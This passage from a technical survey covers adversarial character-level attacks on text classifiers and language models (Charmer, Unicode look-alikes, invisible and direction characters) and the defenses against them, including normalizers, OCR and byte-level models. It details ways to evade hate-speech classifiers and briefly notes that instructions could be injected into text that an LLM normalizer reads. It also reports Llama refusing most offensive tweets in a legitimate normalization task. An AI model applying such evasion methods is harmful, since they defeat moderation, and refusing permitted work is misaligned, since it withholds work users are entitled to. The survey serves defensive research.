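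*A Fast Randomized Algorithm for Massive Text Normalization* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction much like the connected components, but links words differently. Its program, FLAN, cuts words into overlapping pieces of three, five and seven letters and uses random hashing to find words that share many of them. It repeats this 20 times, drops links that appear fewer than four times, and replaces every word in a component with the most frequent one. Because FLAN learns from real text, it can cover misspellings that are many edits away from the correct word. On Twitter data it mapped "amazinggggg" to "amazing", but it also lost fidelity by mapping "morningstar" to "morning".

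FLAN was built for speed, and it processed hundreds of millions of lines of shopping searches and product titles in about four hours. It doesn't guarantee that a typo will be matched to the right word. For example, the pieces of "movie" are "mov", "ovi", "vie" and "movie", and the typo "mobie" contains none of them, so only an accidental match could link the two. When Jiang and colleagues randomly altered one or two letters of every word in 60% of the SST-2 sentences, FLAN raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.4%.

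Other encodings give a word and its misspellings similar codes instead of identical ones. Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva (2019), in *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections*, computed each word's representation by hashing, without a stored vocabulary. Misspellings lowered the accuracy of their classifiers by 2.94% on average, compared with 11.44% for BERT. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, trained a small network to turn each word into 256 numbers that change little when someone misspells the word, and reported much better resistance to typos and character attacks. Similar codes preserve more information than shared ones, but they don't allow the exact check, because each misspelling still gives the model a slightly different input.

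Many Chinese characters sound alike, and people often type the wrong one, so characters with the same sound form natural clusters. The tokenizer in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) first spells every character by its pronunciation in Latin letters. A character and any wrong one with the same sound then produce identical tokens.

*What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose when different words share one code, although it did not study typos. Small models were trained on Chinese Wikipedia, some on characters and some on pronunciations with tone marks. About a fifth of the character tokens that had a counterpart in the pronunciation vocabulary shared it with another token. For instance, "quán lì" can mean "with full effort", "rights" or "power". In a test of choosing the grammatical sentence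 from a pair, accuracy was 68.4% with characters and 61.2% with pronunciations.

In another test, the models chose between words that sound alike apart from tone. In 229 of 1,000 cases, the encoding had made the two words identical. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 88.9% on the remaining pairs, and from 97.3% to 90.8% on comparison pairs that did not sound alike, so similar pronunciation explains only a small part of the loss on the remaining pairs.

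## What happens when the attacker ignores the assumed limits

The exact check on robust encodings covers only the misspellings that Jones and colleagues planned for. Spelling correctors have no such check, but they too learn from a particular set of typos. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used their search program Charmer to attack both defenses, first under five limits and then without them:

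- Repeated edits: the attacker may not edit the same word twice.
- First letter: it stays as it is.
- Last letter: it stays as it is.
- Short words: words of fewer than four characters are off limits.
- Other characters: the attacker may use only lowercase English letters.

A word here is anything between two spaces. The last limit also stops the attacker from splitting a word in two, because a space is not a letter.

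These limits combine the rules of two earlier papers and match neither exactly. Pruthi and colleagues also allowed at most two edits per review, exempted very common words such as "the", and replaced letters only with those on neighboring keys. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, allowed edits to three-letter words. Charmer could make up to ten edits and use any letter as a replacement, so even with all five limits, the corrector faced a stronger attacker than the one Pruthi and colleagues used.

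### Results with and without the limits

The test used BERT and 872 film reviews from SST-2, and the table gives attack success rates (ASR).

| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR, all limits | Accuracy under attack, all limits | ASR, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Typo-corrector | 88.53% | 70.34% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Robust encodings | 83.94% | 0.96% | 83.1% | 100% |

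The first row shows that the limits alone hardly protect a model, so the 0.96% is due to the encodings. That is 7 of the 732 reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. It is also consistent with the exact check by Jones and colleagues, whose accuracies on SST-2 (83.1% clean, 80.7% robust) imply that no attack within their set could flip more than about 2.9% of correct predictions.

The corrector was already weak within the assumed limits, where Pruthi and colleagues had measured 68.0% accuracy against two edits. An attacker who could make more edits and choose any letters reduced accuracy to 26.3%.

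Abad Rocamora and colleagues then lifted one limit at a time and kept the other four:

| Limit lifted | ASR, typo-corrector | ASR, robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Other characters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First letter | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last letter | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Repeated edits | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |

Lifting the limit on short words made no difference to the encodings, as expected, since their clusters already cover edits to three-letter words.

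The 5.46% for repeated edits probably makes the encodings look safer than they are. Charmer chooses its edits one at a time, and the first edit to a word usually leaves the word's code unchanged. When that happens, the model's loss doesn't change either, so Charmer has no guidance on where to place that edit. Only a second edit to the same word would take it outside the typos the encodings were designed to handle. A search that tried pairs of edits within one word would probably succeed much more often.

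### How one edit can erase a word

The encoding rule suggests why the other limits matter so much, although the test did not check this explanation. The typos "chrming" and "charmming" get the same code as "charming". "Xharming" is also one edit away, but its first letter has changed, so it is not on the list of typos for any word. It therefore gets the shared placeholder, which gives the classifier no information about the word. The attacker can then move on to the next word that reveals the review's sentiment. Deleting the first letter instead gives "harming", a different word with a negative meaning.

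One of the successful attacks shows both effects. The review was "it 's a charming and often affecting journey", and Charmer changed three words to "æharming", "aff ecting" and "journ ey". The classifier received "it 's a ___ and often adolf eating ___ early", where each blank marks a placeholder. The foreign letter erased "charming". The added spaces were worse, because the encoder treats each half of a split word as a separate word, and it gave some of the halves the codes of unrelated words.

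The corrector also fails when the attacker adds a space inside a word, because it returns one word for each string it receives and can't join the two halves. For example, it turned "ch rming" into "cold running".

None of this contradicts the guarantee, which doesn't cover "æharming". But the guarantee is useful only if the attacker is limited to the typos it covers, and a spammer has no reason to stick to those.

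### Whether the looser edits stay readable

The limits exist to keep text legible, but the examples above suggest that an attack can break them and succeed without producing nonsense. Most readers will recognize "ch rming" and "journ ey".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that successful attacks on the corrector changed the text less without the limits, needing an average of 1.28 edits instead of 2.08. A similarity score, which compares vectors that another model computes for the original and edited sentences, rose from 0.85 with the limits to 0.90 without them. For attacks on the encodings, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.88, but the 0.92 comes from only seven reviews.

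Model scores can be badly wrong about typos, though, and they don't replace a test with readers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give an example using perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less likely. GPT-2 assigned 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd", so a harmless typo raised the score far more than reversing the verdict did. Pruthi and colleagues did ask people to judge attacked reviews, but showed them only edits that kept to the limits.

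Some edits that ignore the limits change the meaning of the text. In an attack on undefended BERT, Charmer turned "not able to be searched" into "Got able to be searched". This removes the negation, so the model's original answer may no longer be correct. The edit broke three limits by replacing the first letter of a three-letter word with a capital G. But the limits don't always prevent changes in meaning. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which stays within them, changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really lies the newest benefits".

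So the 100% figures may include a few reviews that a person would also misread. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the attacks on the corrector needed so few edits. The rule against creating new dictionary words, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues later used for CLIP, limits how an edit can change the meaning but allows it anywhere in the word.

### Possible repairs and what they cost

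The simplest repair deals with foreign letters, digits and punctuation inside words, for example by removing them before encoding. "Ch$arming" then becomes "charming", and "ch$rming" becomes "chrming", which the encoding already covers.

Another way is to add such strings to the list of typos. For the inner letters, this should not reduce fidelity, because it links no new words. If two words share a typo that contains a dollar sign, as "fun" and "fin" share "f$n", they can differ only where the dollar sign stands. A single ordinary edit therefore turns one into the other, so the clustering has already linked them.

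Spaces are harder to handle. A program can't delete them all, and deciding which ones belong in the text means looking at neighboring strings together. The exact check relies on encoding each word separately, so it would not work in its present form. BERT-Defense, the corrector by Keller and colleagues, tries different ways of dividing a string into words, but it offers no guarantee.

Covering the first and last letters would also be expensive. It raises the number of variants of "the movie was miserable" from about 432 million to 4.7 billion, but the number of variants is not the main problem. At present, two words can share a typo only if they have the same first letter and the same last letter, so a chain of linked words can never leave that group. Without this restriction, chains can run through much of the vocabulary:

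1. "Good" and "god" are already linked, since dropping an "o" turns one into the other.
2. "God" and "bad" would now be linked as well, because both can become "bod".
3. With connected components, "good" and "bad" would therefore become identical.

A sentiment classifier could hardly work with such codes. Agglomerative clustering would probably keep these three common words apart, but an attacker could then move a word from one code to another, which would lower robust accuracy instead.

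When Jones and colleagues used connected components, the loss of clean accuracy rose from 4.8 to 13.5 points as they extended the defense from reordered inner letters to any single edit inside a word. Covering the outer letters as well, or two edits per word, would link many more words and should reduce clean accuracy further.

The corrector has no clusters to merge, so its designers could train it on a wider range of typos. It would then have to choose among more candidates for each string, and it still could not rejoin a split word.

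### Whether adversarial training does better

Abad Rocamora and colleagues prefer adversarial training, but the 20.34% attack success rate against it is not directly comparable with the 100% rates against the corrector and the encodings. The attacker could make only one edit in the adversarial training test, but ten in the others.

For the corrector, the average number of edits makes a fair comparison possible. Let s be the share of successful attacks that needed only one edit. All the others needed at least two, so the average is at least

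s + 2 × (1 − s) = 2 − s

Every attack succeeded, with an average of 1.28 edits per review. Reviews that needed more than one edit needed at least two, so a single edit must have been enough for at least 72% of the reviews that the system had classified correctly. The table compares how the three versions of BERT handle one edit of any kind, anywhere in the review.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR, one edit | Accuracy under attack |
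|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33% |
| Typo-corrector | 88.53% | at least 72% | at most 25% |
| Training with Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69% |

Adversarial training therefore remains preferable to the corrector, though it lowers clean accuracy by about 1.3 points. More surprisingly, the corrector did worse than no defense. One likely reason is that it replaces strings it doesn't know with real words that may carry the wrong sentiment. In one review, Charmer changed "astounding" to "antounding", an edit that respects all five limits, and the corrector turned this into "annoying".

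The evidence against the encodings is less clear. Three of the successful attacks on them used one, two and three edits respectively, so the 100% figure may overstate how easily a single edit defeats them. If something does restrict the attacker to inner letters, the encodings have better evidence than Charmer training. Their robust accuracy covers an edit in every word of the review, whereas the test of Charmer training allowed only one edit and relied on a search.

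Nobody seems to have published a retest of either defense since 2024, so it is still unknown how often one unrestricted edit defeats the encodings, or how much of the 98.09% would remain if they also covered punctuation and foreign letters. The latter depends on how many of those attacks relied on spaces.

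## Handling look-alike and invisible characters

Readers can see that "æharming" is not quite "charming", but some character edits leave no visible trace. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, calls each character's number its code point. The Latin "a", for example, is U+0061 (the digits are hexadecimal). The word "paypal" can look the same in several versions:

| Version of "paypal" | Code points |
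|---|---|
| Latin letters only | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C |
| Zero-width space after "y" | 0070 0061 0079 200B 0070 0061 006C |
| Letters in reverse order between two direction controls | 202E 006C 0061 0070 0079 0061 0070 202C |

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian. The output was "PayPal" with Latin letters, but "папа" ("father") with the Cyrillic "а".

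Direction controls are meant for text that mixes scripts, such as an English phrase in an Arabic newspaper. Boucher and colleagues stored the number in "Send money to account 1234" backwards and added a control that made it display correctly. A model translating the sentence into French gave the account number as 4321.

Unicode also has combining marks, which attach to the character before them. An "é" can be one code point (U+00E9) or an "e" followed by a combining accent (U+0301). An attacker can add such marks to letters that normally have none, though the marks are usually visible.

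In experiments by Boucher and colleagues, one hidden change significantly lowered the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most models useless.

### Unicode normalization

Unicode defines standard procedures, called normalization forms, for replacing equivalent characters with one agreed version. NFC combines a letter and its combining accent into a single code point where one exists, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace characters that Unicode lists as variants of others, such as decorative letters.

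| Input | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| "e" and a combining accent | "é" as one code point |
| Mathematical bold "𝐚" | "a" |
| Full-width "ａ" | "a" |
| "10²" | "102" |
| Cyrillic "а" | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | unchanged |
| Direction control | unchanged |

The Cyrillic "а" stays because it is a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of the Latin one. NFKC therefore undoes decorative fonts but none of the three disguised versions of "paypal". It can also damage ordinary text, for example by turning "10²" into "102".

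### Skeletons

Unicode Technical Standard 39 covers look-alikes across alphabets. Its table maps each confusable character to a prototype, the character or characters that represent its whole group. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) reproduces some entries for "e", including the Cyrillic "е" and the "℮" printed on food packages, neither of which NFKC changes.

The standard turns a string into a "skeleton" as follows:

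1. Apply NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. A further procedure first puts text with mixed directions into display order.

Let s(x) be the skeleton of a text x, and suppose a classifier f takes only skeletons as input. If an attacker turns x into x′ by swapping characters only for others with the same prototype, then s(x′) = s(x), so f(s(x′)) = f(s(x)). Robust accuracy against this attacker therefore equals clean accuracy, and measuring it requires no search over attacks. Robust encodings rely on the same principle but have to merge many ordinary English words, whereas skeletons merge few.

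Unicode skeletons merge some ordinary English characters. The prototype of "m" is "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. The digit "1" and the capital "I" both become "l", and "0" becomes "O", which turns "I am 10" into "l arn lO". Skeletons are meant for comparing strings, such as a new account name with existing ones. A model trained on normal English would handle skeletons badly, so a text normalizer usually needs a smaller table that only maps foreign characters to Latin letters.

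Any table of look-alike characters can be incomplete. In *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, Deng and Linsky (2020) trained a network to compare the shapes of characters and predicted over 8,000 previously unknown homoglyphs. Early checks suggested that many of them were real.

### Damage to legitimate text

Deleting every zero-width character and direction control stops attacks that use them, but these characters also have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise connect. Persian needs it in common verbs such as "mi-khāham" ("I want"), where it separates the prefix without adding a space. Several Indian scripts use joiners and non-joiners to choose between letter forms. In emoji, a joiner combines a woman and a laptop into one picture of a woman at a computer, and deleting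 it leaves two separate pictures.

Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters does more harm to text in other alphabets. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") would become the English word "cop", and most Russian sentences would become a mixture of two alphabets. Removing accents does similar harm by changing words such as the German "schön" ("beautiful") into "schon" ("already").

One compromise is to convert only words that mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian words unchanged. This misses words that an attacker writes entirely in look-alikes. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, collected 2,433 disguised spellings from offensive tweets, and 172 of them contained no Latin letters.

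### Meta's text normalizer

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, combined hand-written rules in a program for Meta. The program needs no training and processes about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor. It has three kinds of rule:

- For characters inserted into words, it counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word does not look like a web address, it turns them into spaces and joins the single letters that remain.
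- For look-alikes, it uses fixed tables that map Unicode characters to keyboard characters.
- For censored insults, it has a list of common terms and restores a word if the first and last letters and the length match and punctuation replaces letters in between.

Bitton and colleagues tested it with five hate-speech classifiers that earlier researchers had trained on difficult examples written by people. The table shows scores averaged across the five classifiers.

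| Change to the text | Score without normalizer | Score with normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Added spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The rules almost completely undo the first three kinds of change and don't hurt results on clean English. They do little about added spaces, which also defeated the spelling corrector and the robust encodings.

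Some models already have part of this protection. In a separate test, models judged whether one statement follows from another. Zero-width characters did not change BERT's score but lowered that of RoBERTa, a related model, from 62.1 to 35.5. BERT's tokenizer discards these characters, which would explain the difference. ALBERT, another related model, lost only 0.7 points to decorative fonts but 9.6 to Unicode look-alikes, as one would expect because its tokenizer applies NFKD.

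A program made these changes at random, without adapting to the normalizer. Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write attacks, and gave them the normalizer's code halfway through the session. On the resulting 98 texts, the normalizer raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the texts used typos or keyboard look-alikes, which the rules do not cover. Bitton and colleagues consider the gains sufficient even against adaptive attackers, but 1.8 points is weak support. They recommend combining the normalizer with retraining. They tested the normalizer only on English.

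### Giving the model each character's appearance

A model could also avoid tables by representing each character as an image. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) drew each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and used the 576 brightness values as its vector. Characters that look alike then get similar vectors without any training.

The program VIPER replaces each character, with probability p, with one of up to 20 similar characters. An easy version only adds an accent to letters. A harder one picks characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter. Six people could still recover at least 93% of the characters at p = 0.8, but three programs that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal accuracy at p = 0.4.

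Eger and colleagues compared four defenses:

- training on text that VIPER had altered with p = 0.2
- picture vectors in place of learned character vectors
- both together
- a rule that replaces each nonstandard character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark whose picture is closest

Against the harder version at p = 0.5, training on altered text improved part-of-speech labeling by about 12 points, measured as a percentage of the clean score. Using picture vectors alone made labeling slightly worse, but combining the two methods improved it by about 20 points. Eger and colleagues suggest that the large network between the characters and the output weakens the effect of the picture vectors unless training includes altered text.

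The replacement rule restored nearly normal performance against accents, with a small loss on clean text. Against the harder version, it did worse than the combined defense on most tasks. At p = 0.9, even with the combined defense, performance on one task, grouping words into phrases, was below 60% of its clean score.

Comparing pixels is a crude way to measure similarity, which is part of the problem. A small raised "s" covers different pixels from a normal "s", so their vectors differ even though any reader recognizes both as an "s". *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) also notes the reverse error, where many of the nearest neighbors of "Q" do not look like a "Q".

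The results provide little evidence about an adaptive attacker. VIPER alters characters at random positions, and Eger and colleagues deliberately avoided attacking with the picture vectors that the defense used. At p = 0.1, VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24% of toxic comments. In 55% of those cases, it had happened to alter one of 20 offensive words on a hand-made list, so an attacker who targets such words should succeed more often.

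### Reading the text as an image

Another approach renders the whole text as an image, then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into characters. The image contains no zero-width characters and shows the letters in display order. If two inputs produce identical images, the OCR program returns the same text for both, even if their code points differ. Blessing, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe OCR as the main existing defense against malicious Unicode.

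This guarantee no longer holds if the image changes. Blessing and colleagues found that adding small visible specks to the text with combining marks could cause OCR errors too. OCR also makes mistakes on clean text, such as confusing "rn" with "m", and it takes extra computation for every input. An OCR program limited to English letters will lose emoji and other scripts, while a multilingual one has to identify which alphabet an "a" belongs to.

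The OCR program has to be trustworthy. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how someone could tamper with an OCR program so that a small patch in an image makes it insert invisible characters. Removing such characters after OCR as well as before would block this attack.

Some models work directly on an image of the text and never convert it back to characters. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, render a sentence as an image, cut the image into overlapping strips and turn each strip into a vector for a translation model. Their models translated clean text nearly as well as ordinary ones and noisy text much better. PIXEL, a language model by Rust and colleagues (2022), was trained to fill in hidden patches in images of text. It did slightly worse than BERT on languages written in Latin letters but was more robust to character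 attacks. As with OCR, edits that leave the image unchanged can't affect these models, but a visible typo still changes their input.

### Language models that restore the letters

Fixed tables go out of date. In a collection of offensive tweets, Cooper and colleagues found look-alikes that had not appeared before in every year from 2009 to 2022. They therefore asked large language models to restore the text, in two ways:

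- The indirect method replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore and asks the model to fill in the blanks.
- The direct method leaves the characters in place and asks the model to replace them with the right Latin letters.

Both prompts included up to ten worked examples. Cooper and colleagues tested them with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 28,746 tweets with real disguised spellings inserted, and on 700 real tweets that people had restored by hand. The table gives the average edit distance to the correct text. The last column gives the average F1 score that four hate-speech classifiers then achieved on the real tweets. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were hateful with the share of hateful tweets that were flagged. Unidecode is a common program that converts text to plain Latin characters.

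| Normalization | Distance, inserted spellings | Distance, real tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 10.69 | 0.40 |
| NFKD | 6.59 | 10.80 | 0.32 |
| Unidecode | 4.04 | 6.95 | 0.41 |
| Llama, indirect | 4.33 | 12.96 | 0.42 |
| Llama, direct | 2.73 | 10.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 2.10 | 7.08 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 1.03 | 3.44 | 0.65 |
| By hand | – | 0 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini with the direct method did almost as well as people. NFKD did not help because most of the look-alikes were Cyrillic. Unidecode converts Cyrillic letters, but by sound instead of shape. The Cyrillic "р" looks like a "p" and sounds like an "r", so "apple" written with that letter can become "aprle".

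The direct method had an advantage because the model could use shapes from its training data. The indirect method discards them, so a word written entirely in look-alikes becomes a row of underscores.

Training the classifiers on disguised tweets, without restoring the text, raised the average F1 to 0.83. Training and testing them on GPT-4o-mini's direct restorations gave 0.92, close to the 0.93 for restoration by hand. So normalization still helped when labeled examples of the attack were available.

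The language models also introduced errors. Both sometimes censored swear words with asterisks, which removes evidence that a hate-speech classifier needs. Llama often refused to process offensive text, and with one set of examples it refused 95% of the tweets. The method also assumes the text is in English, since both prompts treat any non-Latin character as a disguise.

Cooper and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the normalizer. Such an attacker could look for characters that the model doesn't recognize. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tested whether popular language models could identify individual look-alikes when asked directly. The models identified many of them, but most failed on one version of the digit "7" that people read easily. The attacker could also try adding instructions for the normalizer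 to a tweet, since the tweet becomes part of the prompt.

### Words that the context does not reveal

If a model can't recognize a disguised character, it has to guess it from the surrounding text. That often works for a common word, but seldom for a digit or a name. Moffett and Dhingra (2025) measured how much context helps in *Close or Cloze?* by disguising one word in each of 5,000 scientific abstracts. They asked a model to restore the word, first without any context and then with the whole abstract.

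Llama 2 13B restored 57% of visually disguised words without context. Given the abstract, it restored half of the words it had missed, while Mistral 7B restored only 36% of those it had missed. With context, both models also got 8% to 10% of the words they had previously restored wrong. An attacker can choose which words to disguise, and has good reason to pick those that are hard to guess from context.

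Moffett and Dhingra then trained a small repair model to restore visually disguised words. It is based on ByT5, which reads bytes instead of word pieces. The program sends the model only words with characters outside the basic English set, so plain English text passes through unchanged.

They tested it using Mistral 7B to classify hateful, offensive and toxic comments. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a random offending comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Disguising half the words in each comment lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.65, and the repair model raised it to 0.77.

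That result depends on which look-alikes the repair model was trained on. The table shows how many words the model restored for each of three sources of look-alikes, with and without examples from that source in its training data.

| Source of look-alikes | People | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode names | 83.0% | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Pixel similarity | 47.2% | 66.8% | 39.1% |
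| LEGIT, a collection of disguised words rated for legibility | 60.4% | 76.4% | 36.5% |

The model beat people on disguises from all three sources when it had trained on them, but did worse than people on any source missing from its training. Moffett and Dhingra conclude that it largely memorizes which character stands for which letter. If so, it works much like a fixed table, although it can also use its knowledge of English words to choose between candidates. An attacker who knows how the program selects words can avoid unusual characters and write "h@te", which never reaches the repair model.

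## Models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces

Moffett and Dhingra's repair model takes bytes as input, and a classifier or language model can do the same. This removes the subword tokenizer, which turns a small typo into a large change in the input.

A byte is a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter and two to four for most other characters. The typo "youneg" then looks like this (bytes in hexadecimal):

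| Input format | "young" | "youneg" |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | young | you, neg |
| Bytes | 79 6F 75 6E 67 | 79 6F 75 6E 65 67 |

The byte-level model still gets the five bytes of "young" in the same order, plus one more. If it has learned to treat similar byte sequences similarly, its internal vectors may change less.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much the tokenizer contributes to this by counting the edits between the token sequences of the clean and noisy text and dividing by the length of the clean sequence. At a noise level of 0.1, this ratio was 0.09 to 0.11 across five tokenizers for word-level noise and 0.66 to 0.86 for character-level noise. Replacing a tenth of the letters in an English text would change its byte sequence by only 0.1 on the same scale.

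The argument concerns only the input, though, and the network must still identify the word the bytes stand for. The translation model that Belinkov and Bisk tested built its word vectors from letters, yet its French score fell from 42.5 to 8.3 when every word had a keyboard typo.

### CharacterBERT, CANINE and ByT5

Reading bytes also makes the input longer, because a token covers about four bytes on average. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, compares every position with every other, so an input four times as long requires 16 times as many comparisons and four times as much computation in the rest of the network. The early designs differ mainly in how they deal with the longer input.

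*CharacterBERT* (2020) keeps one vector per word but computes it from the word's letters with a small network of filters, so the sequence doesn't get longer. The paper tested the model's handling of typos on a medical task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each word had a fixed chance of a typo (a letter added, dropped or replaced, or two swapped). With 40% of words misspelled, CharacterBERT scored about 5 F1 points higher than a BERT model trained on the same kind of text. On clean text, it scored less than 1 point higher. Pre-training took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT, but the finished model ran about as fast.

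CANINE, which Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *CANINE*, introduced, drops words altogether. It works as follows:

1. Eight hash functions turn each character's code point into eight short vectors, which the model joins into one. Two characters may share one of the eight, but hardly ever all of them.
2. A single transformer layer compares characters within blocks of 128.
3. A filter reduces every four positions to one, so that 2,048 characters become 512 positions.
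4. A 12-layer transformer like BERT's processes the result.

The speed is close to BERT's. Clark and colleagues cite BERT's sensitivity to misspellings as one motive, but their main result is on clean text, where CANINE beat a multilingual BERT by 5.7 F1 points on multilingual question answering. CANINE's fixed groups of four characters may be a weakness because one added letter shifts every later character to a different place in its group. The layer in step 2 may reduce this effect.

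*ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) makes the fewest changes to an existing model. It adapts Google's multilingual model mT5 to read bytes and moves the parameters mT5 used for its vocabulary into the rest of the network. The paper tests both models, at 1.23 billion parameters each, on judging whether one sentence follows from another when the text contains character-level noise that neither model saw in training.

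| Noise | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Each character dropped with 10% probability | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| Each character repeated 1 to 3 times with 20% probability | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| All capitals | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Random capitals | 61.9% | 73.8% |

ByT5 lost about 10 points on average and mT5 about 18. These error rates are much higher than those in ordinary text. If each character has a 10% chance of being deleted, 41% of five-letter words lose at least one character, whereas the ordinary German text that Karpukhin and colleagues used had typos in about 2.4% of its words.

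Adding dropped letters to the training data shrank the difference between the two models' losses from 6.9 points to 2.0, so training on the noise gave mT5 much of the robustness that ByT5 got from reading bytes. Adding random capitals widened the difference from 13.3 points to 24.2, because ByT5 learned to ignore them and mT5 did not.

Pre-training ByT5 took about a third longer than pre-training mT5, although it covered a quarter as much text. In use, ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 on a task with long inputs and one-digit answers. It was about as fast as mT5 at converting single words into phonetic spelling.

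### Grouping bytes with the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net

Later designs recover the lost speed by grouping bytes before the most compute-intensive part of the network. These groups vary in length with the text, unlike CANINE's.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, called their groups patches. A small language model first estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v. Its uncertainty is the entropy

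H = − sum over all v of p(v) log p(v)

A new patch starts where H exceeds a threshold, usually at the beginning of a word. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

At each position, this model's encoder looks up vectors for the byte itself and for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end there, so replacing one byte changes 33 of these sequences (3 + 4 + … + 8). The typo also makes the following bytes harder to predict, which may add a patch boundary. However, the other lookups in the same word don't change, so the model keeps some evidence of the original.

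H-Net, by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries along with everything else. From the encoder's output at each byte it computes two vectors, q and k, and the boundary score at byte t is

p_t = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of q_t and k_(t−1))

A new group starts when the score is at least 0.5, meaning the two vectors point in clearly different directions. The best version groups twice, first bytes and then groups of bytes. In an example with the spaces removed, H-Net still often placed boundaries between words.

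Both groups of researchers tested their models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the right continuation of a short text from four options, so guessing scores 25%. They used the same five kinds of noise as the ByT5 test. Within each comparison, the first two models had the same computing budget and neither had trained on noisy text. Llama 3.1 had 16 times as much training data as the other 8-billion-parameter models.

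| Noise | Llama 3 (tokens) | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 (tokens) | Smaller transformer (tokens) | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Dropped letters | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Repeated letters | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
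| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 28.0% | 44.1% |

Unlike ByT5, the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net lose no accuracy on clean text at equal compute. On noisy text, the Byte Latent Transformer leads by an average of 8.2 points and H-Net by 8.6. In the Byte Latent Transformer paper, Pagnoni and colleagues print an average that is 0.8 points lower than their five scores imply.

About four fifths of H-Net's lead comes from the two changes of capitalization, which have little to do with spelling. Converting the input to lowercase would easily undo both changes, although it would also remove the capitals that mark names. On dropped letters, H-Net's lead of 4.0 points was no larger than its lead on clean text, but both models scored so close to chance that the comparison is weak. The Byte Latent Transformer's results are better evidence, since its lead grew from 1.5 points on clean text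 to 4.4 with dropped letters and 9.6 with repeated ones. Llama 3.1's scores show that more training data helped the tokenized model nearly as much on most kinds of noise.

Grouping bytes makes a large difference to accuracy. Hwang and colleagues also trained two models that process every byte separately, again with the computing budget of a tokenized transformer. These models scored 40.5% and 42.0% on clean HellaSwag, against 54.5% for the transformer. Under noise, all three averaged about 31%, so the byte-level models lost fewer points only because their clean scores were lower.

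### Newer models and a controlled comparison

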